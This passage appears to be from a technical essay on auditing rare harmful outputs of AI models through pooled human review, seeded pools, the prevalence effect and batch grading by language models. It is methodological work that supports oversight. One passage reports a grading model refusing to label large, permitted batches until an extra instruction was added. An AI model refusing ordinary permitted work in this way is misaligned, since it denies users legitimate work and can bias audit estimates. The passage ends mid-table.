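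Other sources have similar problems. Users mostly report answers that shock them. Testers who try to provoke harmful answers tend to use extreme requests, and their prompts may look out of place among ordinary conversations. An auditor could sample harmful answers from an altered copy of the model, as Angell and colleagues did, but those answers may be more explicit than the original model's. Seeding also makes positives more common, and reviewers may miss fewer of them as a result. In the running example, one seeded pool for every ten ordinary ones nearly triples the share of harmful pools.

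An auditor who can't get a representative set of harmful outputs can sort the planted ones by subtlety, measure sensitivity for each group, and report a range of harm rates. With the detection rates above, 39 positive pools in 1,000 would mean a harm rate of 0.08% if all the model's harms were blatant, and 0.34% if all were subtle.

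## Crowd workers asked to count items in a batch

A laboratory machine takes about as long to test a pool of 96 specimens as to test one, but a person may not be able to review 96 AI outputs much faster in a batch than one at a time. The closest thing to a direct test of this is *Counting with the Crowd* (2012), in which Marcus, Karger and colleagues paid crowd workers either to label photographs and tweets one by one or to estimate how many in a batch had some property.

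The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Labellers clicked a button for every item on the page. Counters looked over a page of items and typed one number, such as roughly how many of the people were male. Counting batches held 5 to 150 items. Labelling batches held only 5 to 20, because workers were slow to take on longer labelling tasks. Each setting had 1,000 tasks, and each task paid one cent regardless of its size.

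The items were photographs of faces, drawings of coloured shapes, and tweets, and the researchers already knew the right answers. When 10% of the faces were male, batches of 150 gave a 95% interval one percentage point wide after fewer than 100 counting tasks. The fastest labelling method, with batches of 20, needed almost 600. Workers generally took less time to count 150 faces than to label 20. The results for shapes were similar.

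Nearly all of this saving came from fitting more faces into each task. Even if nobody makes a mistake, an interval that narrow takes about 13,800 faces, which is 92 batches of 150 or 690 batches of 20. The reported numbers are close to these, so glancing at a face while counting gave about as much information as labeling it. The interval measures only how much the estimates varied, so it would not reveal whether workers tended to undercount. But after all 1,000 tasks, with careless workers filtered out, counting was about as accurate as labeling.

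Counting lost its advantage as the share of men approached 50%. Workers spent about as long on a batch with 10% men as on one with 50%, and Marcus and colleagues suggest that a few odd ones out are easy to spot, but that it is hard to tell 20 men from 25 among 50 faces. *Surpassing Humans and Computers with JELLYBEAN* (Das Sarma, Jain and colleagues, 2015) found a similar limit with simulated microscope images. Workers made few mistakes with up to 20 or 25 cells, but with 75 cells they were off by about five on average. A pool of AI outputs would rarely contain more than one harmful output, so the difficulty would be in finding it rather than in counting.

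The experiment provides less evidence about very low rates. The rarest property Marcus and colleagues tested appeared in 1% of items. They wanted to plan database queries, where an error of a few percentage points matters little, but an interval one point wide is useless for estimating a harm rate of 0.1%.

### Why the tweets went wrong

Workers had to recognise three kinds of tweets: those that shared information, those that described what the writer was doing, and those that asked followers a question. Labelling tweets gave larger errors than labelling images, but the estimates were still usable. Errors in the counts reached 50%, apparently in percentage points, since the paper measures error that way elsewhere. Workers spent less time on a batch of 50 tweets than on a batch of 50 images, although the task was harder.

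Marcus and colleagues blame the lack of visual "pop-out" in text. A person can take in many pictures at once, and one with an unusual colour or shape stands out before the viewer looks directly at it. Sentences look much alike, so a person has to read them to know what they mean. A programmer's question about how to kill a child process contains the same alarming words as a threat, and a dangerous dose of a drug can differ from a safe one by a single digit.

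Low pay may also have contributed. In a later experiment, workers who set their own pace took 4.25 seconds to judge whether a tweet was positive. At that speed, 50 tweets take about three and a half minutes, so a worker who read every tweet would have earned about 17 cents an hour. Marcus and colleagues doubt that their page design was the main problem, but they did not test whether better-paid workers would have read the tweets properly.

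Nobody seems to have repeated the counting experiment with text. *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (Krishna, Hata and colleagues, 2016) is the closest thing to a follow-up. It tested how well people can judge items that flash past on a screen, and one result supports the pop-out explanation. When images changed every tenth of a second, workers asked to press a key for each dog caught 94% of the dogs. Workers asked to press it for each image without a dog caught only 31% of those images, because they had to check the whole picture to be sure. A reviewer likewise has to check the whole pool of 50 answers before declaring it harmless.

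### Counts and yes-or-no verdicts

Marcus and colleagues needed counts because the properties they were estimating were common. If 10% of faces are male, only about one in seven million batches of 150 contains no men, so asking workers whether a batch contained any men would have yielded no useful information.

When harms are rare, a count of the harmful outputs in a pool is only slightly more informative than a yes or no on whether there are any. In pools of 50 at a harm rate of 0.1%, a correct count carries about 2.5% more information than a correct yes or no, because so few pools contain more than one harmful output. At 1% the advantage is 29%, and at 5% the count carries more than four times as much information. Counts also remain useful if the harm rate is so much higher than the auditor expected that every pool would get a yes.

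However, a careless count can distort the estimate more than a careless yes. Suppose an audit has 40 pools of 50 outputs and one reviewer enters "10" for a harmless pool. This error adds half a percentage point to the estimated harm rate, while a mistaken yes adds only about 0.05 points.

Marcus and colleagues dealt with careless counts by comparing workers with one another. Their filter drops anyone whose average answer is more than 14 percentage points from the overall average, recalculates that average, and repeats until the average settles. In one test, two workers with errors of about 46% and 26% had done more than half of the 1,000 tasks. The filter reduced the error of the final estimate from 16.64% to 0.06%.

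The same filter would be useless for rare harms. If the true rate is 0.1%, a reviewer who enters zero for every batch without reading anything is off by only 0.1 percentage points and agrees with most of the honest reviewers.

Marcus and colleagues proposed a second safeguard that would work better, though they tried it only in simulation. To expose workers who agree on a false answer, researchers hide a varying number of known items in each batch and subtract that number from the worker's count. If a worker reports fewer men than the researchers planted, the corrected count is negative and the worker was clearly careless. An auditor who collects counts could likewise plant confirmed harmful outputs in every batch. If reviewers give yes-or-no verdicts instead, the right answer for every pool with a planted output would be yes, so the planted outputs have to go into separate seeded pools.

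### Full reading puts a ceiling on the saving

In O'Neill and McLure's cost model, larger pools reduce the cost of running tests but not the cost of obtaining the items. Sobel and Elashoff's *Group-Testing with a New Goal* (1971) describes a survey of rats from the harbour of a large city. A technician searched tissue from the rats for bacteria under a microscope. Catching a rat cost almost nothing compared with this search, so it made sense to combine tissue from several rats.

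*Single and multi-objective optimal designs for group testing experiments* (Yeh, Wong and Zhou, 2025) assumes that every pool costs the same, whatever its size, only for studies where the test is the main expense and forming larger pools takes negligible extra effort. Pooled review of AI outputs doesn't meet the second condition, because each output added to a pool takes more effort to read.

Let a be the fixed time per verdict, for tasks such as opening a page and recording the answer, and let b be the time it takes to read one output. Reviewing a pool of k outputs then takes a + bk. If R is the information from one pool divided by the information from one output reviewed alone, pooling reduces the time needed for a given precision by a factor of

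saving = R × (a + b) / (a + bk).

With an accurate reader, an output never provides more information in a pool than alone, so R is at most k. Putting k in place of R gives

saving ≤ k(a + b) / (a + bk) < (a + b)/b = 1 + a/b.

No pool size can beat this ceiling if reviewers read every output in full.

At a harm rate of 0.1%, a verdict on a pool of 50 outputs provides about 49 times as much information as a verdict on a single output. If each verdict involves ten seconds of overhead and each output takes 60 seconds to read, a single verdict takes 70 seconds and a pooled verdict takes 3,010. Pooling therefore provides about 1.13 times as much information per hour (49 × 70/3,010), and with these timings the ratio can't exceed 1.17. Reading 2,000 outputs one by one would take about 39 hours, while reading them in 40 pools would take about 33.

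The next table applies the formula to other costs, again for pools of 50 and a harm rate of 0.1%.

| Kind of review | Fixed time per verdict | Time per item | Ceiling | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers, quick verdict | 10 seconds | 60 seconds | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Long answers, one-minute form per verdict | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 2 | 1.9 |
| Short posts, quick verdict | 10 seconds | 4 seconds | 3.5 | 3.3 |
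| Assay with one price for any pool | Any | 0 | None | 49 |

Even laboratories can reach the ceiling. In the Kenyan malaria study, it was about 11 for the cost of materials but only about two for hands-on labour.

Long reading times also make the best pool much smaller. For rare harms and an accurate reader, the most efficient size is roughly √(2a/(bp)). With the same ten and 60 seconds, that is 18 outputs, compared with about 1,600 if reading took no time, and pooling still saves only a factor of 1.15. *Cost considerations for efficient group testing studies* (Huang, Huang and Shedden) found the same tendency for an infection with a prevalence of 7% and a test with unknown error rates. Its best designs use three pool sizes, and most of the information about prevalence comes from the middle one. That middle size was ten when recruiting a person made up 20% of the cost of a single test, and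 about seven when it made up 40% or more. In the reading example, the corresponding share is 86%.

Reviewers might save time by stopping at the first harmful output, since one is enough to mark the whole pool as harmful. But they still have to read every harmless pool to the end. At a harm rate of 0.1%, they would read an average of 48.8 outputs in each pool of 50, and the saving would rise from 1.13 to 1.16 times. Stopping early helps much more at a harm rate of 5%, where they would read about 18 outputs per pool, but harm that common is easy to measure without pools.

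A better page design could avoid most of the overhead without pooling the verdicts. Marcus and colleagues suggest showing workers a dense grid of items and having them click the ones that have the property. Reviewing fifty outputs on one page, with a tick box beside each, would cost little more than a pooled verdict and would also show the auditor which outputs were harmful. This is the better choice when reviewers read everything anyway.

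An inaccurate reader could exceed the ceiling only by raising one false alarm per pool, which is unlikely for people. A language model that reads a whole batch at once has its own costs and errors.

### When skimming pays

Pooled review by people can save a lot of time only if they read less. Suppose that a reviewer skims and notices a harmful output with probability s, raises no false alarms, and works with pools small enough that few contain two harmful outputs. The chance of a yes is then about skp. For a chance this small, the Fisher information per verdict is about

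(sk)² / (skp) = sk/p.

A verdict on a pool of k outputs takes time a + bk, where a is the fixed time per pool and b is the reading time per output. When the pool is large, this is close to bk, so the information per hour is proportional to s/b, where s is the reviewer's sensitivity. A reviewer who reads twice as fast but misses a quarter of the harmful outputs provides 50% more information per hour than one who catches them all.

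If skimming takes 10 seconds per output instead of 60, and sensitivity falls from 100% to 60%, a pool of 50 takes 510 seconds and each hour provides about 3.5 times as much information as full reading. Skimming would still provide more information per hour than full reading if sensitivity were 20%. The gain comes mainly from faster reading, since the same reviewer would gain almost as much by skimming outputs one at a time if the overhead were small.

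Krishna and colleagues measured this trade-off between sensitivity and speed. They showed workers a stream of 100 items that advanced automatically, and told them to press a key for each positive item and not to worry about missing some. With polka-dot patterns, workers took 378 milliseconds on average to react. To work out which items the workers had meant, the researchers accounted for these delays and combined key presses from several workers who had seen the items in different orders. In the comparison group, workers went at their own pace, and three workers judged each item by majority vote.

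The table gives the total time all workers spent on each item. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of positive items found. The last column is the gain in recall per second of work.

| Task | Own pace: time | Own pace: recall | Rapid: time | Rapid: recall | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects and activities in images | 5.1 s | 96% | 0.5 s | 81% | 8.6 times |
| Positive tweets | 12.75 s | 97% | 1.25 s | 84% | 8.8 times |
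| Articles on a given topic | 43 s | 94% | 4 s | 81% | 9.3 times |

The gain is large partly because the rapid method was compared with three careful workers, and an audit might use only one. But even a single reader who worked at the careful pace and missed nothing would collect only about a third as much information per hour as the rapid method did on tweets or articles.

These are good results for text, though the texts were easy to label. The articles averaged 105 words and covered topics such as "housing" and "gas", which a worker can often recognise from one or two words. A slur or an explicit threat might be as easy to spot. Bad medical advice in a friendly, well-written answer would probably be much harder, and nobody has measured how often a skimming reader would notice it.

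Reviewers who skim are also more likely to miss unusual harms than typical ones. In the image tests, 72% of the positives that workers missed were unusual examples of their category. A harm rate estimated from skimmed outputs will therefore mostly reflect typical, obvious harms.

False alarms make up a larger share of flagged items as positives become rarer. In Krishna and colleagues' test, one image in 20 was positive and 97% of the images the rapid method flagged were correct, which implies a false alarm on about 0.13% of the negatives. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, but a harm rate of 0.1%, about six in ten flagged outputs would be harmless. Only about 200 of every 100,000 outputs would be flagged, so a second reading of them would take little time.

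The harm that reviewers miss is harder to correct for, because the auditor has to know how much they miss. Huang and colleagues recommend assuming values for the error rates in small studies, because estimating them there adds too much random error. In large studies they recommend estimating the rates, because the bias from a wrong assumption matters more. That advice suits a laboratory test whose past error rates are known, but reviewers' skimming speed and attention vary too much for an auditor to safely borrow a figure from elsewhere, even in a small audit.

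Measuring sensitivity uses only part of the time that skimming saves. In the 33 hours needed to read 40 pools in full, reviewers could skim 236 pools at ten seconds per output. If 29 of those pools were seeded and the true sensitivity was 60%, the standard error at a harm rate of 0.1% would be about 43% of the rate, including the uncertainty about sensitivity. If reviewers instead read the 40 pools in full and missed nothing, the standard error would be about 71% of the rate.

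Full reading needs the same check, because careful reviewers also miss things. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) used a language model to highlight keywords that might break a rule for people who review reported content at Google. Over two weeks with the highlights, the reviewers' recall was nine percentage points higher than in the two weeks before, and their precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 11 points higher. They must therefore have been missing at least 9% of the harmful content before the change.

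The highlighting helped reviewers find more harm in each hour, but they still read the content rather than scanning it, and review time did not change significantly. The reviewers had volunteered for the feature, and the two periods covered different content, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Thomas and colleagues also warn that such help can bias reviewers towards agreeing with the model. In an audit, reviewers might then skim past any harm that was not highlighted, so the seeded pools should include some harmful outputs without highlights.

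## Medical labellers who miss rare positives

Even careful reviewers miss some harmful outputs, and they may miss a larger share when harm is rare. Psychologists have found this pattern in many kinds of search and call it the prevalence effect. If it holds for people reading AI outputs, a reviewer's sensitivity depends on the harm rate the audit is meant to measure.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The students knew what share of the images showed blasts but got no feedback on their answers. When 10% of the images showed blasts, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average.

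Taking a majority vote among seven students slightly raised the miss rate, because a majority usually misses a positive when each voter is likely to miss it. If three reviewers each catch 30% of harmful outputs independently, a majority vote catches only 22%. Flagging every output that any reviewer flags would catch 66%, but with more false alarms.

### How much rarity matters

Much of the early evidence comes from simulated baggage screening, in which people search X-ray images for weapons. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which misses rose considerably when the share of bags with a gun or knife fell from 50% to 2%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a fourfold rise in misses in a baggage task when the share fell from 50% to 1%.

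In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) found the same effect with dashcam videos. People watched clips a third of a second long and said whether each showed a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road. The researchers varied how common hazards were and what feedback people got.

| Feedback | Misses when hazards were more common | Misses when hazards were rarer |
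| --- | --- | --- |
| After every clip | 18.2% (hazards in 50% of clips) | 39.7% (in 4%) |
| After every clip | 36.6% (in 10%) | 56.9% (in 1%) |
| Only after a miss | 16.1% (in 50%) | 25.6% (in 4%) |
| None | 23.6% (in 50%) | 26.6% (in 4%) |

The figure for 1% is rough, because each of the 32 participants saw only five hazards at that rate. Half of them had read a warning that people often miss rare events, but the warning made no significant difference.

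When targets are rare, people want more evidence before they say yes, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. They don't seem to get worse at telling targets from other things. In the driving experiment with full feedback, false alarms fell from 8.6% of safe clips to 1.4% when hazards became rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards saying no at low prevalence, but no consistent change in how well people could tell targets from non-targets. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

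*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, possibly because the task was easy. But Lyu and colleagues found that people who received feedback sometimes missed even the most obvious targets once these were rare, so reviewers may also miss blatant harms.

### When rarity makes people say yes more

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they saw neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they judged innocuous ones unethical. This happened even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist it.

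Lyu and colleagues proposed that feedback explains the difference. They showed people dots on a scale from blue to purple and cut the share of blue ones from 50% to 10%. People who learned after each dot whether they were right called fewer dots blue, while people without feedback called more of them blue. Without feedback, people may notice that they are calling dots blue less often and suspect that they have become too strict. People who get feedback see that more of their mistakes are false alarms, so they become stricter.

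In more realistic tasks, removing feedback tends to cancel the prevalence effect without reversing it, as it did in the driving experiment. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) found this with both novices and medical professionals.

Reviewers of AI outputs seldom get feedback, since nobody knows the right answer for most outputs. But they usually know that harm is rare, and the students who missed half of the blasts also knew that positives were rare and got no feedback. Reviewers could therefore either miss harm or flag harmless outputs. Judging an AI answer is more like deciding whether a request is unethical than like looking for a gun. If a model stops giving blatantly harmful answers, its reviewers may start to flag tasteless jokes, and the measured harm rate would then fall by less than the true rate. A precise written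 definition of harm would probably limit this.

### The DiagnosUs experiment

DiagnosUs is an app whose users compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. Epping and colleagues recruited 290 users to look for blasts and randomly assigned them to four groups. In every group, two thirds of the images came from an unlabelled stream in which 20% of the cells were blasts, and the other third had known answers. Only the images with known answers gave users feedback and counted towards their place on the leaderboard.

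The researchers made blasts 20% of the known images for two of the groups and 50% for the other two. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no, and the other used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

When the feedback was 20% blasts, individual users missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts in the unlabelled stream and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. When it was 50% blasts, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer. The share of blasts among all the images they saw rose only from 20% to 30%, so the feedback probably mattered more than the images.

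Epping and colleagues then tried to correct the probabilities afterwards. If q is the probability that a user gave, the corrected probability f comes from

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(q / (1 − q)) + β.

Here β moves all the answers up or down, and α makes them more or less extreme. The researchers first fitted both numbers to the known images for each user separately. They then averaged the corrected answers of nine users per image and fitted the formula again to the averages. The next table shows the results for the groups with 20% blasts in their feedback.

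| Answers | Misses | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One user, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One user, corrected | About 60% | About 3% |
| Nine users, yes-or-no answers combined | 28% | Under 3% |
| Nine users, corrected only before averaging | About 55% | Under 3% |
| Nine users, corrected before and after averaging | About 9% | About 3% |

Correcting each user separately made the misses worse. Epping and colleagues suggest that each user had seen too few known images for a stable correction. After this correction, the averages were far too low. When the average across nine users put the chance of a blast between 29% and 43%, the cell was a blast about three times in four. The second correction raised the estimates for many of these cells above 50%, which removed most of the misses.

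The final labels would put the share of blasts at 20.6%, close to the true 20%. But with the same error rates and a harm rate of 0.1%, reviewers would flag 3.1% of outputs, nearly all of them harmless. The correction would also need refitting. If reviewers kept giving the same answers to the same outputs, an answer that meant a 50% chance of harm when 20% of outputs were harmful would mean only a 0.4% chance when 0.1% were.

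### One correction for all rates

The DiagnosUs experiment held the true rate fixed, so the driving experiment better shows what happens when the rate changes. With hazards in 50% of clips, people caught 81.8% of them and raised false alarms on 8.6% of safe clips. Suppose an auditor measures these error rates and then uses them to correct a survey in which 4% of clips show a hazard. People now report hazards in 3.8% of clips, which is below the 8.6% false alarm rate the auditor expects, so the usual correction gives a hazard rate of minus 6.6%. The correction gives the right answer if the auditor instead uses the error rates people actually had at 4%.

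A less extreme change can also mislead. Suppose a new model cuts the harm rate from 10% to 1%, and reviewers miss harmful outputs as often as the drivers missed hazards at the same rates. Ignoring false alarms, they would flag 6.3% of the old model's outputs and 0.43% of the new model's. The harm rate would seem to fall about fifteenfold instead of tenfold, because the reviewers became less willing to flag outputs as the model improved. An auditor who kept using the old sensitivity would estimate the new rate at 0.68%, about a third too low.

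The error is small when two models have similar harm rates. On the same trend, a true halving of the harm rate would look like a fall of about 55%. The error grows when rates differ by several orders of magnitude. If reviewers lost a third of their remaining sensitivity with every tenfold fall in the harm rate, they would catch 43% of harmful outputs at a rate of 1%, 29% at 0.1% and 19% at 0.01%. Nobody knows whether the decline continues like this. Caruso and colleagues note that few studies have tested prevalences below 1%, where most published harm rates lie.

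### Whether pooling makes harm seem more common

At a harm rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who judges outputs one at a time should say yes about once in a thousand verdicts. If the outputs are grouped into pools of 50, 4.9% of pools should get a yes because they contain at least one harmful output. If reviewers are stricter when yes is rarely the right answer, pooling should make them less strict and more sensitive. In the driving experiments, people missed 57% of hazards at a prevalence of 1% and 40% at 4%.

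Visual search gives this idea some support, because a search display is itself a kind of pool, in which a person looks over a dozen or more items and gives one answer. Psychologists use displays of 12 letters, half of which contain a target, as their example of high prevalence, even though only about 4% of the letters are targets. But when researchers make targets rarer, they usually lower both the share of displays with a target and the share of items that are targets, so we can't tell from the results which one people respond to.

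With pooling, reviewers can also miss a harmful output because they never read it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked people's eyes as they searched displays of 24 letters for a rare T or O. In the ordinary condition, people missed 32% of the targets, and had never looked at more than half of those they missed. This mistake is easier to make when skimming a pool than when seeing one item at a time.

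As a rough illustration based on the driving figures, suppose reviewers recognise 43% of harmful outputs when they judge outputs one at a time, and 60% of the harmful outputs they read in a pool. Pooling then raises sensitivity only if they read more than about 71% of the outputs in each pool.

To find out which effect is stronger, a developer could give three groups of reviewers the same 100 confirmed harmful outputs mixed with different numbers of harmless ones:

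| Task | Outputs | Harmful share of outputs | Share of verdicts that should be yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single outputs, harm rare | 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| Single outputs, harm common | 250 | 40% | 40% |
| Pools of 40, at most one harmful output in each | 10,000 | 1% | 40% |

Software would record which outputs the pool reviewers opened. If they recognise harm in those outputs as often as the reviewers for whom harm is common, strictness would depend on how often a yes is right, and pooling would help. If they do no better than the reviewers who see rare harm one output at a time, strictness would depend on how rare harm is among the outputs, and pooling would not help in this way. The harmful outputs they never open would show how much harm they miss by reading in bulk. At a minute per output, the experiment would take about 340 hours of reading, and it could reliably detect a difference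 in sensitivity of about 20 percentage points. No group should get feedback, since it would change their strictness.

### Using known cases to keep reviewers steady

The DiagnosUs result suggests that an auditor can make reviewers more willing to call an output harmful by giving them feedback on known cases that include many harmful ones. The effect can last. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) analysed 24 earlier DiagnosUs contests in which 803 people judged images of skin lesions. Feedback in a contest with 20% cancers made people less willing to call a lesion cancerous in their next contest, while feedback in one with 50% made them more willing. The delay between contests made no significant difference. If harmful outputs are as rare among the known cases as in real traffic, feedback could therefore make reviewers miss more of them.

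Airport security systems in many countries already use known cases, projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and giving the screener immediate feedback. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not.

In three of their own experiments, the researchers mixed 50 displays that always contained a target into 150 ordinary ones. In one, the share of targets that people found in the ordinary displays rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. The benefit was similar whether or not people got feedback on the added displays, so it probably came from seeing targets more often. It also depended on which targets people saw. Detection of the letter that appeared in most of the added displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the rise for the other letter was not statistically significant. In another experiment, people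 got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the added displays.

This is a reason to vary the planted outputs in an audit. If they are mostly slurs, reviewers will probably get better at spotting slurs but not at spotting bad medical advice. The sensitivity estimated from the seeded pools will then be too high for other harms.

Other attempts have been less successful. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect. Only bursts in which targets were common and searchers got feedback improved detection. They also raised false alarms, so an audit that used them would need to check flagged outputs a second time.

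An auditor can estimate a harm rate even when reviewers' sensitivity is low, as long as it is known and stable. Seeded pools, which contain a planted harmful output, can help the auditor measure sensitivity and keep it stable if there are enough of them. Without seeding, a fall in the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% cuts the share of harmful pools of 50 from 4.9% to 0.5%. If a fifth of all pools are seeded, the share of harmful pools that reviewers see falls only from 24% to 20%, which should hardly change how strict they are.

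The prevalence effect is also a reason to mix seeded pools with ordinary ones, since reviewers will probably miss fewer harmful outputs in a separate test full of them. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping the cases used for feedback apart from a monitoring set with the same prevalence as real data. That works when 20% of cases are positive, but when harms are rare, such a set contains almost nothing harmful, as with a random validation subset.

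## Language models and image networks that grade many items at once

People take nearly fifty times as long to read fifty answers as to read one, and how readily they call an answer harmful depends on how often they see harmful ones. A machine might avoid both problems. Developers already use language models to grade outputs, and one prompt can hold dozens of them. For a model to work as a pooled test, grading a batch would have to cost much less than grading the same outputs separately, and the model would have to catch a single harmful output among many harmless ones.

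### What a shared prompt saves

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. A grading prompt contains instructions, such as the definition of harm and a few examples, followed by the output to be graded. In batch prompting, several outputs share one copy of the instructions. A batch of k outputs then costs a + bk, as with human readers, but a is now the price of the instructions and b the price of one output and its label. Batching can again cut the cost per output by at most a factor of 1 + a/b.

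In *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting*, Xu, Zhao and Xie (2026) measured these costs for three Qwen3 models. With one item per prompt, the instructions made up 59.5% of the cost of sorting news items by topic and 90.1% of the cost of solving maths problems. Batching could therefore cut the cost by at most a factor of about 2.5 for the news items and 10 for the maths problems. Batches of 16 news items cut it by a factor of 2.3, and batches of eight maths problems cut it by a factor of 4.7.

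Chatbot answers are often long, which limits how much batching can reduce the number of tokens a grader reads. If the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each answer takes 500, the reduction is at most a factor of 3. Batches of ten already achieve a factor of 2.5, so an auditor has little to gain from batches of 50.

### How well models label items in batches

*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of batch prompting so far. Eight commercial models labeled 3,962 tweets about content moderation, for which trained assistants had already agreed on the right labels. The models received the tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000 and answered four questions about them, such as whether a tweet was relevant to the subject.

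For six of the eight models, accuracy in batches of 100 was within two percentage points of accuracy on single tweets, and the token cost was about 84% lower. Batches of 25 gave most of that saving. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.1 points at any batch size. The two exceptions, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more, partly because many of their responses were unreadable. For comparison, the human coders disagreed with each other on 6% to 21% of labels, depending on the question.

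In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, Hilbig (2026) found problems with much smaller batches, of ten texts per prompt, on political science tasks. Average quality hardly changed, but some models returned unusable output, such as a broken list or a label that wasn't among the options. Gemma 4 26B did so for 72% of items when sorting Mexican information requests by topic. On a task about protest news, gpt-5.5 did so for 68% of items and Qwen3-30B-A3B for 51%. With one item per prompt, 0.064% of outputs were unusable across all models and tasks.

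These failures are hard to predict from the batch size. On the protest task, gpt-5.5 failed less often with 20 items per prompt (40%) than with ten. Detecting incivility in tweets by members of Congress is closer to grading for harm. On that task, the model failed on 10% of items in batches of ten and 16% in batches of 20.

Accuracy can also drop suddenly as batches grow. Xu and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models' accuracy held steady in batches of fewer than about 16 news items or eight maths problems, then fell sharply, especially for the smallest model. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) found that label quality stayed flat as batches grew from 10 items to 50, but the share of items with no label rose from 2.9% to 41.5%.

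An auditor can see a failed response and send the batch again. Dropping failed batches is riskier, because harmful content may have caused the failures. Pipal and colleagues had to add an instruction for GPT-5-nano after it refused to label some large batches, apparently treating the request as outside its intended use. Suppose a grader refuses half of the pools of 50 that contain something harmful and 5% of the clean ones. If the auditor drops the refusals, they will estimate a true harm rate of 0.1% as about 0.05%, even if the grader labels every remaining pool correctly.

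### Why high accuracy says little about rare harm

Pipal and colleagues' results are encouraging for researchers who label tweets, but they don't show that a model can estimate a harm rate of 0.1%, because 59% of the tweets were positive on their yes-or-no question. Accuracy is a poor measure when the harm rate is 0.1%, since a grader that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

A two-point loss in accuracy could have a small or very large effect on an estimated harm rate, depending on which errors cause it. If the errors are all misses, sensitivity falls by 3.4 points in a set with 59% positives, which would lower the estimate by about a thirtieth. If they are all false alarms in a stream with a harm rate of 0.1%, the grader wrongly flags 20 of every 1,000 outputs, when only one in 1,000 is harmful. The false alarm rate is higher still if it is carried over from the tweets. Only 41% of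 the tweets were negative, so a two-point loss there means false alarms on 4.9% of negatives, or 49 times the harm rate in the stream.

The models also gave every tweet its own label, so nobody tested a pooled verdict. An auditor who has a label for each output doesn't need the group-testing formula and can just count the flags.

*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) tested conditions closer to those of an audit. Two models screened the titles and abstracts of research papers for five literature reviews, either one at a time or in batches of 20. The share of papers that belonged in a review ranged from 2.9% to 53%.

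Batching changed the share of papers that Llama-3.3-70B marked as relevant. In the four reviews where fewer than a fifth of papers were relevant, that share rose by between 3.5 and 10.5 percentage points. In the review where 53% were relevant, it fell by 25.3 points. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may drift towards marking a middling share of each batch as relevant, though their experiment can't confirm this. GPT-5-mini's share changed by less than one point in the three reviews with the fewest relevant papers.

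In the review with 3.5% relevant papers, for example, the published totals imply that batching made Llama find 29 of the 71 relevant papers that it had previously missed, miss 13 that it had previously found, and wrongly include another 72 papers. Sensitivity rose by about 23 points and the false alarm rate by 3.6 points. That may be a good trade-off for somebody writing a review, but in an audit of a model with a harm rate of 0.1%, the same rise in the false alarm rate would be 36 times the harm rate.

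Telling the model how rare positives were did not help. Hida and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt giving the true share of positives, and Llama did not change any of its 6,642 batched decisions.

### Image networks that mix their inputs

A method for moderating images is much closer to a laboratory pool. In *Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning*, Liang and Zou (2020) modified an image-recognition network to check up to 16 pictures for a firearm in one pass. Such a network processes a picture through a series of layers, each turning the previous layer's numbers into more abstract features.

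The simplest way to pool pictures is to average their pixels, but this worked badly. The network caught 92% of firearms with two pictures averaged together and 64% with four. The better method ran the first fifth of the layers on each picture separately, then merged the results by keeping the largest value of each feature. The remaining layers ran once on the merged features and gave a yes or no for the whole pool. A strong sign of a gun in one picture could therefore survive the merging, whereas averaging would have diluted it.

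The test set had 48,800 pictures, of which about 0.1% showed firearms. After the network flagged a pool, it checked the pictures in that pool individually. With merged features it found every firearm, even in pools of 16. The version that used the least computation merged pictures in stages and split positive pools into smaller ones before testing single pictures. It used 26% as much computation as individual testing.

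The first-round verdicts, however, were poor for estimating a rate. Liang and Zou give the number of tests in each round, which is enough to calculate how many pools the network flagged. The next table is based on the assumption that each of the 50 firearms was in a different pool.

| Pictures per pool | Pools flagged | Share of clean pools flagged | Rate from the basic formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
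| 2 | 117 of 24,400 | 0.3% | 0.24% |
| 4 | 195 of 12,200 | 1.2% | 0.40% |
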